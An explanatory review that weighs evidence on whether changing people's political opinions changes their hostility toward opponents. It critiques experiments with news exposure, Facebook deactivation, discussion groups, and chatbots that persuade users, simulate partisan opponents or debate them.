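The remaining question is whether changing one *causes* the other to change. This is what matters for an AI assistant, which acts on people during a conversation, and a correlation can't settle it. Suppose that partisan television makes people both more extreme and more hostile, and that neither affects the other. For each person,

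extremity = P + u and hostility = P + v

where P is the influence of partisan television, and u and v are everything else that affects each outcome. If P, u and v are unrelated, and u and v vary equally, then

correlation = variance of P / (variance of P + variance of u).

If P has a variance of 4 and u and v each have a variance of 1, the correlation between extremity and hostility is 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppose an assistant then gives people good arguments for a more moderate position. Their extremity falls because u falls, but P and v stay the same, so their hostility does not change. An evaluator who used the correlation to infer hostility from extremity would wrongly report a large drop in hostility.

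Feelings about the other party can also influence opinions. Ryan and colleagues (2020) surveyed the same Americans before and after the outbreak of COVID-19. Their dislike of the other party before the outbreak was strongly associated with their later views about the pandemic. Those views can't have caused the earlier dislike, because nobody held them yet. The dislike may have shaped the views, for instance by making people reject whatever the other party recommended. But older opinions, such as distrust of government, could have caused both.

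If feelings shape opinions in this way, the two will be correlated, but persuading someone on an issue need not make them any friendlier.

### Experiments that measured both

Experiments with news, social media and discussion groups come closer to testing causation, because researchers randomly assigned who experienced a change and then measured both opinions and hostility.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Opinions | Feelings |
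|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Opposing instead of like-minded news on Facebook | No detectable change | Slightly less hostile |
| Allcott and colleagues | Four weeks without Facebook | Less polarized | Smaller gap score, but within the range of chance |
| Hobolt and colleagues | Like-minded instead of mixed discussion groups | Parties further apart | Larger gap score |

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. Levy offered a random third of them one-click subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest received no offer. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted, and Facebook's algorithm then decided which of the outlets' posts they saw. Two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

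The news did not change opinions. On an index of views about current issues and political figures, people offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative outlets differed by 0.005 standard deviations. The largest effect consistent with the data was 0.8% of the distance between liberals and conservatives. Levy also checked whether some people had moved toward the outlets' views while others had moved away from them, and found no evidence of it.

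Hostility did fall. People offered opposing news scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization than people offered like-minded news. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the difference was 0.06. Their gap score on the thermometer was about one point lower, though that estimate alone could be due to chance. The change came from people feeling warmer toward the opposing party, not from cooling toward their own party.

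These effects are tiny, and more than half of the participants did not answer the second survey. But people's ratings of the other party changed while their opinions did not, which is some evidence against the idea that these ratings only record disagreement. Perceived disagreement could still have fallen if people learned that the other party was less extreme than they had thought. Levy tested for that and found no significant change in how far away people placed the parties.

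Levy's preferred explanation is that participants learned their opponents' reasons. Dana might read that some people want less immigration because they worry about the wages of the lowest-paid workers. She might not find this concern important enough to change her mind, but it could persuade her that they aren't bigots. The component of the index that changed most fits this explanation, because it measured how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view. If Levy is right, hostility depends partly on what people think their opponents' reasons are, and an assistant could affect it without changing anyone's position.

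In Levy's data, people who see more like-minded news are more hostile, but the effect of such news in the experiment was only 26% to 34% as large as the correlation implied. The rest of the correlation presumably reflects hostile people choosing it.

Participants in this study could ignore the outlets, whereas an AI experiment usually assigns people to a conversation, which may make a backlash more likely. An earlier Twitter study that paid people to follow opposing accounts found a backlash, and Levy suggests this may be because the payments exposed people who would otherwise have avoided such content. However, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, looked for a backlash in both attitudes and feelings and found little.

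In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The headline result was a reduction in "political polarization", an index of several measures. The clearest change was that views on policy issues became less polarized. The gap score also fell, by 2.09 points according to Levy, but not by enough to rule out chance.

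This experiment is poor evidence that opinions can change without feelings changing, the reverse of Levy's result. The estimated fall in the gap score was about twice as large as Levy's, but the study was too small to measure it precisely.

Deactivation also left people less informed about the news, increased their time with friends and family, and improved their reported well-being. Any of these changes could have affected opinions or feelings separately.

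Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, invited 724 supporters of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties to online sessions about a government plan to tighten the asylum rules. After a five-minute video, most of them discussed the plan for half an hour in groups of six to eight. Some groups had supporters of only one party, and others were evenly split. The researchers did not tell participants how the groups were made up, but most people in the single-party groups noticed that everyone voted the same way.

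Before the discussions, Conservatives rated their support for the plan at 7.8 out of 10 on average and Labour supporters at 2.2. Like-minded discussion widened this distance by well over a point compared with mixed discussion. It also left the gap score about 5 points higher, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The score fell by 3.2 points in the mixed groups and rose by 2.0 in the like-minded groups, so more than half of the difference came from the mixed groups. The thermometers measured feelings toward parties, but trait ratings of the other party's supporters also became more negative in like-minded groups than in mixed ones.

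This result is compatible with the idea that changing opinions changes feelings, but the composition of a group could also affect each outcome separately. People in a mixed group heard arguments against their position, which might moderate their opinions. They also met several opponents who turned out to be ordinary people, which might reduce their hostility whatever the arguments were. Hobolt and colleagues cite an American experiment by Erik Santoro and David Broockman in which contact reduced affective polarization without any argument. Supporters of opposing parties talked by video about their idea of a perfect day.

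The results for each party also give some reason to doubt that the change in opinion caused the change in feeling. Opinions moved among both Labour and Conservative supporters, so if they had caused the change in feeling, feelings should have moved in both parties too. Feelings did move among Labour supporters, but among Conservatives, like-minded discussion had no detectable effect on the trait ratings or on how attached they felt to their own party and how hostile they felt to the other. The thermometer result is less clear, because the effect among Conservatives was not statistically significant but was only slightly smaller than the effect among Labour supporters.

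Differences in personality or strength of partisanship did not explain the contrast. The researchers suggest that supporters of a party in opposition may be quicker to turn against the other side, but they call this speculation.

None of the three experiments changed opinions while keeping everything else about the other side the same. That would require an argument about a policy with no opponents present and no news about their party. A conversation with a chatbot can come close to this, and in some AI experiments either opinion or hostility has changed without the other.

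## Experiments with chatbots that try to change the user's mind

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could moderate people's opinions on US aid to Ukraine and whether their feelings toward opponents would also change.

### More moderate opinions, similar feelings

In December 2024, 811 Americans rated what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping aid at its current level. Walter excluded everyone who chose 4, the most popular answer, because the aim was to move everyone else to that position.

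Participants could then chat for six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had their rating. For half of them, it also had instructions to move their rating to 4 and a list of fact-checked arguments for each direction. For example, it could tell people who wanted less aid that the aid had cost only about 0.35% of US GDP, and people who wanted more that the US had already provided about $175 billion.

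This bot reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points compared with a control bot (d = 0.42). Most people's positions did not change.

| Change in distance from the midpoint | Moderating bot | Control bot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Stayed the same | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Moved farther away | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Same distance, other side | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives also narrowed, from 1.86 points to 1.58, while it barely changed in the control group. About a month later, Walter surveyed the same people again in what looked like an unrelated study, with a different design and researcher's name. About 70% took part, and the effect on distance was still statistically significant. Participants who didn't connect the two surveys would have had little reason to try to please the researcher, so at least part of the change was probably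 real.

The control bot wasn't neutral, although Walter calls it that. It also discussed Ukraine, and its instructions were to make sure that people felt validated and "leave the conversation with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". An earlier version of Walter's paper describes it as a bot that confirms people's existing views. The 0.39 points are therefore the difference between a bot that argued for the middle and a bot that argued for the user's own position. The control bot doesn't seem to have made many people more extreme, since only 6.7% moved away from the midpoint. But it may have kept some people from drifting toward the midpoint through regression to the mean. If so, the measured effect would have been smaller with a control conversation about something else.

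Walter also asked users to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt toward people with "a very different opinion" on Ukraine, how much they thought such people shared their moral values, and how well they could understand them. After the conversation, the two groups did not differ detectably in warmth or perceived shared morals. Users who had talked to the moderating bot said they understood such people better. These users were also slightly less certain of their own opinion, though the control bot may have caused that difference by making its users more certain.

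Opinions therefore changed, but warmth apparently did not. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) reports a similar result. AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on the "democratic reciprocity" they granted their opponents.

Walter's evidence is weaker on feelings than on opinions, because it compares the groups' averages after the conversation without subtracting their starting averages. By chance, the people assigned to the moderating bot started 2.7 points colder toward their opponents (51.4 against 54.1), so a real gain in warmth of about that size could have gone unnoticed. They also started 2.5 points higher on understanding, so some of the apparent gain in understanding was there before anyone talked to a bot. The question about feelings has another weakness, which is that users who ended up at the midpoint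 may have had different people in mind the second time they answered it.

### The same arguments from a bot, a person and a page

In August 2025, Walter ran a second experiment, in which 838 people gave their opinion on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year. It compared three ways of delivering the same list of arguments for and against. One group chatted with GPT-4o. Another chatted with a person from the opposite side of the issue, who could draw on the list and earned a $1 bonus for changing the partner's opinion. The third group only read the list. Both GPT-4o and the human persuaders were supposed to move people to the midpoint, not to their own side.

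The table shows how each group's average changed. Asterisks mark changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Source of the arguments | Distance from midpoint (0–3) | Warmth toward opponents | Perceived shared morals | Understanding of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.14* | +2.5 | +2.9* | −2.7 |
| Human | −0.10 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −4.6* |
| Text | −0.24* | +0.7 | +0.6 | −3.8* |

Walter's introduction describes all three reductions in distance as significant, but the tables show that the reduction for human persuaders was not. The chatbot had no detectable advantage over human persuaders or the plain list, and if anything the list worked best.

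The experiment had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of each change the arguments caused. Regression to the mean is a particular worry because Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so every remaining participant had room to move toward it. Comparisons between the three groups are safer, since regression should affect them about equally.

In Walter's experiment, warmth toward opponents rose by 2.5 points among people who talked to a chatbot and fell by 2.7 among people who talked to a human. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret because the groups started at different levels. Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, required Walter to tell people in advance if they were going to chat with a human. Before the conversation, these people already rated their opponents at 57, compared with 48 in the other two groups,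 perhaps because they wanted to be fair to someone they were about to meet. Their rating then fell to about 54, which was still higher than the chatbot group's final rating of about 50. The human conversations may have reduced warmth toward opponents, but they did not leave people colder than the chatbot did.

Participants also played a dictator game, in which they could share a dollar with someone who had started on the other side of the issue. Average gifts were between 20 and 25 cents in all three groups and did not differ significantly. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 7 or 8 cents, roughly a third of the average gift. Participants had no chance to give to someone who had started on their own side, so small gifts could reflect either hostility or general stinginess. There was also no untreated group, so the experiment can't show whether all three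 sources changed giving by the same amount. The result is therefore weak evidence that conversations leave behavior unchanged.

Walter then found that participants who had moved toward the midpoint tended to say they had learned something new, had come to see familiar facts differently, or trusted the source. Enjoying the conversation did not predict movement once Walter accounted for these factors. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations with more checkable claims persuade people more, although both findings are only correlations.

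Walter also found a correlation in the opposite direction. In conversations with the chatbot, each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 points less movement toward the midpoint. Walter suggests that extra arguments added little new information and had diminishing returns. But the Ukraine bot had instructions to continue until the user was convinced, and the immigration bot worked the same way. Such a bot will use more arguments on people who resist it, so the resistance may be the cause of the extra arguments rather than their effect.

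The human persuaders changed too, moving slightly closer to the midpoint after arguing for it, from an average distance of 1.87 to 1.75. But they also felt a little colder toward their opponents and said they understood them less. Regression to the mean could explain the change in opinion, and the unusually warm ratings before the conversation could explain part of the change in feeling. Still, a researcher who measured only their opinions would have concluded that the exercise had brought the two sides together.

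### Blunt and receptive bots

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) varied how a bot argued, whereas Walter's bots differed mainly in what they argued for. They ran two experiments in January and February 2025 with a total of 1,035 Americans. The first included only Democrats and Republicans, and the second used a sample that resembled the US population.

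Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales, and wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme. These sentences opened a chat with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages. There were four versions of the bot:

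- **Blunt.** It argued against the user's view in language that signaled no openness to it.
- **Receptive.** It also argued against the user's view, but hedged its claims, acknowledged what the user had said and avoided flat contradiction.
- **Listening.** It did everything the receptive bot did and also used active-listening techniques, such as asking a question, at the end of each message.
- **Control.** It chatted pleasantly about the user's experience with firefighters.

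The instructions for the receptive bot came from research on conversations between people. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* defines receptiveness as using language to show "thoughtful engagement with opposing views", which a person can do without conceding anything.

The blunt bot was about as persuasive as the listening bot. In the two experiments pooled, the blunt bot made people's opinions less extreme by d = 0.28 compared with the control conversation, and the listening bot by d = 0.27. Each effect is about 0.3 points on a distance scale from 0 to 5. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly.

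The control group shows how much opinions can appear to moderate without any arguments. Across all participants, including the control group, the average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. If the bots that argued about politics caused a drop of only 0.3 points, people who talked about firefighters must have become less extreme too, by nearly 0.4 points. Regression to the mean is especially strong here because Hruschka and Appel picked each person's most extreme answer out of four. Even so, a drop this large supports the suspicion that some of the moderation in Walter's immigration experiment would have happened anyway.

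Participants' feelings toward people on the other side did depend on the bot's manner. Participants rated a person who would disagree with them on the issue, using a feeling thermometer and then six traits, such as "selfish" and "open-minded". The table shows how much warmer their feelings became after talking to the listening bot than after the other two conversations.

| Listening bot compared with | Thermometer | Trait ratings |
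|---|---|---|
| Blunt bot | d = 0.55 | d = 0.31 |
| Control bot | d = 0.23 | d = 0.31 |

The article does not compare the blunt bot with the control bot directly, but the difference can be estimated from its table. Thermometer ratings were warmer after the listening bot than after the blunt bot by 0.55, and warmer than after the control bot, which discussed firefighters, by 0.23. This implies that ratings were colder after the blunt bot than after the control bot by roughly 0.55 − 0.23 = 0.32. The same subtraction gives zero for the trait ratings.

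For the second experiment, the change can also be worked out in points. Hruschka and Appel split each bot's effect on the thermometer into a part that ran through how much mutual warmth users felt with the AI and a part that did not. They measured both parts from the average of the three groups. Adding the parts gives

listening bot: 2.72 + 0.41 = 3.1

blunt bot: −1.91 − 0.83 = −2.7

The three groups' deviations from the average must sum to zero, so the control group was about 0.4 points below it. Thermometer ratings rose by 1.9 points overall, so warmth toward opponents rose by about 5 points after the listening bot and 1.5 after the control bot, and fell by about 1 point after the blunt bot.

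By this estimate, the blunt bot left users a little over 2 points colder toward their opponents than the control bot did. With some 175 people in each group, a difference that small could be chance. The first experiment suggests a larger difference. Its receptive bot left people about as warm as the control bot did (d = −0.01) and warmer than the blunt bot did (d = 0.55). The receptive bot therefore avoided the damage the blunt bot did, but it didn't make people like their opponents more than the control bot did.

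These values of d look large partly because Hruschka and Appel divided by the spread of people's *changes* in warmth, which is much smaller than the spread of the ratings themselves. In the second experiment, the listening and blunt bots ended up about 6 points apart. Dividing that by the spread of the ratings, about 24 points, would give d = 0.25 rather than about 0.5.

The unreceptive bot also made people's opinions more moderate, so Hruschka and Appel's warning that such bots "could fuel polarization" is only half right. The bot may have increased hostility, but only as measured by the feeling thermometer. Perhaps being contradicted for several minutes irritated people without changing what they believed about their opponents' character.

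After talking to the listening bot, people were also more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them than after talking to the blunt bot (d = 0.29). They reported this willingness in a survey about a hypothetical conversation. The difference in willingness to talk to the same AI again was far larger (d = 1.35), so most of the goodwill seems to have been toward the bot.

Users also copied the bot's tone, writing more receptively to the listening bot than to the blunt one. But when Hruschka and Appel then asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, the groups' replies were equally receptive.

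The researchers measured everything immediately after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long the warmth lasted. Participants may also infer from a bot that is conspicuously gracious about disagreement that the researchers hope for gracious answers. Walter's disguised follow-up survey would have been a good test of this, but it measured opinions on Ukraine, not feelings toward opponents.

### Stories about immigrants

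Campaigners developed deep canvassing for conversations on voters' doorsteps. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a story about someone the policy affects, but doesn't debate. This takes a lot of time and training. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether an AI could do it in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*.

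Researchers randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to a chatbot conversation about either undocumented immigrants or smartphones, with the same structure for both topics. Afterward, people in the immigrant group were less prejudiced than those in the smartphone group (d = −0.12) and more in favor of policies that help immigrants (d = 0.14). The difference in prejudice was still 2.56 points on a 0-to-100 scale five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign.

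It is hard to say what share of the original effect that is. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports that 30–40% of each effect lasted. But if the prejudice scale has a standard deviation of 25 points, the original d of −0.12 is 3 points, and 2.56 points would be most of it. The two versions may use different statistical models. The current abstract reports a lasting effect only for prejudice, so it is less certain that the change in policy support lasted.

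In this experiment, opinion and feeling changed together, by about the same amount. This need not contradict the other two studies, because the feeling measured here was toward undocumented immigrants, the people the policy is about, rather than toward the user's political opponents. Dana, for example, may feel warm toward immigrants and still be cold toward Americans who want fewer of them. Someone whom the AI persuaded to be kinder to immigrants could even have become more hostile toward former allies who were not persuaded.

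Opinion and feeling are also more naturally linked when the feeling is toward undocumented immigrants. Someone who comes to see them as decent people in a difficult situation can easily come to support policies that help them. Supporting those policies is much less likely to lead someone to like the policies' opponents.

The researchers used an AI to analyze the transcripts. The best predictor of change in both outcomes was a sequence in which the AI asked about the user's experience of immigration, the user acknowledged having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change, whereas in Walter's results, learning something new was associated with changing one's mind. But the sequence requires the user to admit a lack of experience, and people who readily do so may be easier to persuade whatever the AI does next. Only an experiment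 that randomly added or removed the stories could rule that out.

Stories also failed to change some users, most often because they believed that the law is the law. Costello (2025) reported on social media that this view was the obstacle for 44% of them. A person can sympathize with an immigrant's story and still hold that view.

### Argument content and manner

Walter's Ukraine experiment and Hruschka and Appel's experiments complement each other because each varied roughly what the other held constant. Walter gave both bots the same instructions about tone, including that users "must like you after this interaction", but had them argue for different positions. Users' opinions diverged, while their warmth toward opponents did not detectably change. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a blunt bot and a listening bot argued for the same side. They changed opinions by the same amount but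 had different effects on warmth.

Users of both the blunt bot and the listening bot came closer to their opponents' position, but users of the blunt bot did not feel closer to the people who held it. This counts against the idea that changing people's opinions should be enough to change their feelings. The simplest explanation is that the content of an argument mostly affects opinions, while the way it is made mostly affects feelings about opponents.

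Levy's explanation for why opposing news made Facebook users less hostile was that they learned their opponents' reasons. The results for the blunt bot also complicate this explanation, because its users heard such reasons too but became no warmer than people who talked about firefighters. Reasons may reduce hostility only when they are presented in a way people can tolerate. Hruschka and Appel's explanation is that people treat a chatbot somewhat like a person, so a good or bad experience with one that argues for the other side affects how they feel about the people on that side.

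Neither study completely separates content from manner. Despite the shared instructions, Walter's users enjoyed and trusted the moderating bot less than the control bot, so the two conversations did not feel the same. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, each bot generated its own arguments, and a bot that has to acknowledge the user's concerns may choose different arguments from one that doesn't. The studies also used different topics, samples and models, and both models are now old. Deep canvassing combines a story, which is content, with patient listening, which is manner, so we can't tell which of them reduced prejudice.

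The difference between the blunt and listening bots is still the clearest evidence from these studies, because both outcomes were measured in the same randomly assigned people. The two bots changed opinions by almost the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27, so a developer who tested only for persuasion would have had no reason to prefer either.

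## Experiments with simulated opponents and role reversal

The bots in Walter's experiments and in Hruschka and Appel's argued for a position but had no party affiliation. Other researchers have told a bot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, or have asked users to argue for their opponents' side. These conversations can also change users' beliefs about where other people stand, which are distinct from their opinions on the issue and their feelings about anyone.

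### Beliefs about where each side stands

*Perceived issue polarization* is how far apart people believe the two sides' positions are. To measure it, researchers ask participants to guess how each party's supporters would answer a question, and take the difference:

perceived issue polarization = |guess for own party − guess for other party|

Suppose Dana guesses that supporters of her own party would rate admitting more immigrants at 75 on average, and supporters of the other party at 15. Her perceived issue polarization is 60 points. If the true averages are 65 and 35, the actual gap is 30 points.

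A conversation might lead her to raise her guess for the other party from 15 to 35. Her perceived issue polarization then falls to 40, though her own support for the policy may stay at 70 and her warmth toward her opponents at 40. A survey of the other party could show that her first guess was 20 points too low, but her warmth rating is a feeling and can't be wrong in this way.

Dana's guess about what her opponents believe may still affect how she feels about them. If people dislike their opponents because of what they think those opponents believe, Dana should warm to hers when she learns that they disagree with her less than she thought, even though nobody has changed their mind.

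Some researchers also report *perceived distance*, the difference between a person's own position and their guess of one party's position. This measure mixes the person's opinion with their belief about the party. If Dana's support drops from 70 to 55 and her guess for the other party stays at 15, her perceived distance from that party falls from 55 to 40, even though her belief about the party hasn't changed.

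### A bot with a party and a stance

Party and opinion usually go together, so it is hard to tell whether a conversation's effect comes from the party or the disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by randomly choosing both a bot's party and its stance.

In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed each answer into a one-sentence statement, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with their statement from 0 to 100, guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it, and rated their warmth toward each party. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 bot, which opened by agreeing or disagreeing with them "from the viewpoint of many" Democrats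 or Republicans.

The baseline was the conversation with the bot that shared the participant's party and opinion, because most political conversations are like that. The table shows how the other three conversations differed from the baseline, in points. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees | Other party, disagrees |
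|---|---|---|---|
| Gap score | −3.12* | −5.29* | −3.02* |
| Warmth toward own party | −2.28* | −1.03* | −0.74 |
| Warmth toward other party | +0.86 | +4.27* | +2.28* |
| Perceived issue polarization | −4.62* | −9.64* | −0.9 |
| Perceived distance from own party | +5.36* | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Perceived distance from other party | −2.18* | −11.30* | −1.4 |

(The figures −0.9 and −1.4 follow from averages that the researchers report for pairs of conversations.)

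An agreeing opponent reduced the gap score the most, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from greater warmth toward the other party. A disagreeing member of the participant's own party also reduced it, but mostly because participants felt less warm toward their own side. Both results look like progress on the gap score, but only the agreeing opponent clearly made people less hostile. The study also had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the disagreeing member may not have made anyone cooler toward their own party; the agreeing member may have made participants warmer toward it instead.

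Participants' own positions did not measurably change. The most informative comparison is between the two agreeing bots, whose instructions differed only in the bot's party. With pilot participants excluded, the groups that talked to these bots differed by 1.3 points in how far they had moved from the midpoint, with a margin of error of about 1.6. Changing the bot's party was therefore enough to change how people felt about the other party, with little or no effect on their views on the issue.

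It also made participants see the other party as 11 points closer to their own position. This fits the idea that people dislike opponents for their presumed beliefs but doesn't prove it, because a pleasant chat with a supposed Republican could have improved both the warmth ratings and the guesses about the other party's position.

The results for the disagreeing bots are harder to interpret. Unlike the agreeing bots, they were instructed to correct the impression that everyone in a party thinks alike, for instance by mentioning that some Democrats support stricter immigration policies. This instruction may help explain why even a disagreeing opponent made people warmer toward the other party.

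Many participants also didn't notice the disagreement. Only 54% of those whose own party's bot disagreed with them, and 63% of those with a disagreeing opponent, said afterward that the bot had mostly disagreed. Among participants who had recognized their bot's stance, the disagreeing opponent raised warmth toward the other party by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. (People who notice polite disagreement may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is no longer fully random.)

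Such mild disagreement was unlikely to change many opinions, and some changes may not show up in the average. On topics other than the economy, people who talked to a disagreeing member of their own party ended up 2.8 points more moderate than the baseline group. On the economy, people who talked to an agreeing opponent ended up 3.6 points more extreme. Both results come from exploratory analyses and need repeating.

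An agreeing opponent raised Democrats' warmth toward Republicans by 5.7 points, but Republicans' warmth toward Democrats by only 2.7.

Kim and colleagues could not check whether participants' guesses became more accurate, because each participant rated a different statement. This matters because the agreeing opponent claimed to speak for many members of its party, whatever the participant had written. If a participant wanted to abolish all border controls, a bot posing as a typical Republican and agreeing would have reduced perceived issue polarization by misinforming them. Participants may have been suspicious, since on average they rated the agreeing opponent below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party.

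At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey. The agreeing opponent's effect on warmth toward the other party had dropped from 4.3 points to 0.5, and the researchers could no longer detect any difference in warmth or in the gap score. People who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as 3.9 points farther from their own position than the baseline group did. This was the only effect that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People who had talked to an agreeing opponent still saw the other party as 4.6 points closer, but this result was not significant after the correction. Beliefs about a party's positions may therefore last longer than feelings toward its members.

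### Talking to a typical opponent

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told bots to answer as an ordinary member of the other party, rather than as an unusual opponent who agrees, and didn't give them any positions. They reasoned that if people have an exaggerated idea of their opponents, even a typical opponent should be a pleasant surprise. They tested this in five studies with 3,960 US partisans.

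In one study, 500 people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements about the environment, such as that they were willing to be inconvenienced to act in a more environmentally friendly way. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought Republicans would disagree with the statements, guessing an average of 2.16, but Republicans mostly agreed, averaging 3.73. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much closer, averaging 3.96 compared with a true average of 4.15.

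Participants then spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4o bot how the other party thinks about environmental policy. Afterward, Democrats' guesses were wrong by an average of 1.05 points, down from 1.68, and Republicans' by 0.54, down from 0.70. The Republican bot was inaccurate, with answers to the six statements averaging 3.08, well below those of real Republicans. But its answers were still much closer to real Republicans' views than most Democrats' guesses had been, so Democrats learned from it.

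Warmth toward the other party rose by 5.1 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans, while warmth toward their own party fell by only about one point. Correcting false beliefs can't fully explain the increase, because Republicans had little to correct and still became warmer. Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more (a correlation of 0.22), but among Republicans the two changes were unrelated (−0.01).

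This study had no control group, so some of the warmth may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers also asked about participants' own environmental views only before the conversation, so they could not tell whether the bot had changed those views too.

A second study, with 679 Democrats, did have control groups. After ten minutes with a Republican bot, participants rated Republicans at 29.2 on average. The average was 17.0 among those who had argued with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, and 17.1 among those who had played Space Invaders. The 12-point difference is large, though 29 is still a cold rating.

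Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that the bots worked mainly by giving information that contradicted stereotypes, rather than by being friendly. They had another AI model score, from 1 to 5, how much the bots' side of each conversation contradicted stereotypes. The bots that represented the other party averaged 2.83, and the cats-and-dogs bots averaged 1.33. But the researchers had instructed the model to give a 1 to any bot that represented no social group, so the cats-and-dogs bots were bound to score low.

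The friendliness scores are better evidence. In the study with Space Invaders, the Republican bot was about as friendly as the cats-and-dogs bot and slightly less empathic, yet it left people much warmer toward Republicans. Friendliness alone therefore can't explain the effect. Two later studies can't separate the effect of the bot's information from the effect of its manner in this way, because their new instructions told the bot to be warm, acknowledge reasonable points on the other side and admit its own party's mistakes.

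### Choosing a real conversation

The researchers also tested whether talking to a bot makes people more willing to meet a real opponent. They asked 1,069 Democrats and Republicans to spend five minutes talking to a bot, either about how the other party sees immigration or about cats and dogs. Participants then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death, and had to do the one they chose.

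In the cats-and-dogs group, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% of those who had talked to a bot representing the other party. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025), but its true size could be very small. The result is still more convincing than a warmth rating because participants had to act on their answer.

The choice doesn't show exactly what changed. No participant had the option of a conversation with a member of their own party, so the political bot may have made people more willing to discuss politics with anybody. The cats-and-dogs bot also had instructions to look for disagreement, and arguing with it may have put some people off another conversation.

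Another of the five studies measured how much people wanted to avoid such conversations. Participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as a mean of 9.7 minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent. But the medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so most people hardly distinguished between the two, while a minority strongly wanted to avoid a human.

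The last study tested how long the warmth lasts. Immediately after five minutes with a Republican bot, Democrats were 9.8 points warmer toward Republicans than a control group. A week later, when 924 of the 1,104 participants answered again, the difference was 1.0 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second analysis, which compared people's ranks because many ratings were close to 0, found a small lasting effect, about a fifth the size of the immediate one. The follow-up measured only warmth, so we don't know whether the corrected beliefs lasted longer.

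### Arguing the other side

Some teachers make students debate for the side they disagree with, hoping that coming up with its arguments will open their minds. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with an AI debating partner. They told the 527 US partisans they recruited that the study was collecting data for AI training, so participants had little reason to suspect it was about their attitudes.

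Most participants debated GPT-5.1 on one of four topics, such as voting by mail or oil and gas drilling, typically for about 16 minutes. Some had to argue for their own view and others against it. The bot always argued the opposite side, so people who argued against their own view heard a fluent defense of what they already believed.

The researchers expected hostility to fall more among people who argued the other side, but it fell more among those who argued for their own view (d = 0.21). They measured hostility using "affective differentiation", which is how much more favorably people judge those who agree with them on the issue than those who disagree, similar to a gap score for issue opponents. People who argued for their own view also moved further toward the other side's opinion (d = 0.20).

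Zhu and colleagues estimate that the change in opinion could explain only 15% of the difference in feeling, or about 0.03 of the 0.21, even though the two effects are almost equal. The remaining 0.18 would have other causes, such as discovering that opponents have reasons for their views. The estimate is uncertain, because the researchers could not randomly assign who would change their mind. Random errors in people's opinion ratings also tend to make such estimates too low.

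Among Zhu's participants who argued for their own view, it made no detectable difference whether the bot tried to win the debate or looked for common ground. This is surprising because in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the blunt bot left users colder toward opponents than the listening bot did. Zhu's participants may have taken the bot's bluntness less personally because they had joined what looked like a role-playing game with a practice opponent.

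Among people assigned to argue against their own view, affective differentiation did fall more when the bot looked for common ground (d = 0.26). But about 17% of them never argued against their own view, which probably weakened the assignment's effects.

Fifty-eight people wrote an essay instead of debating. Arguing for one's own view against the AI moved opinions further toward the other side than writing an essay for that view did (d = 0.43). The difference in feeling was similar (d = 0.33) but just short of statistical significance.

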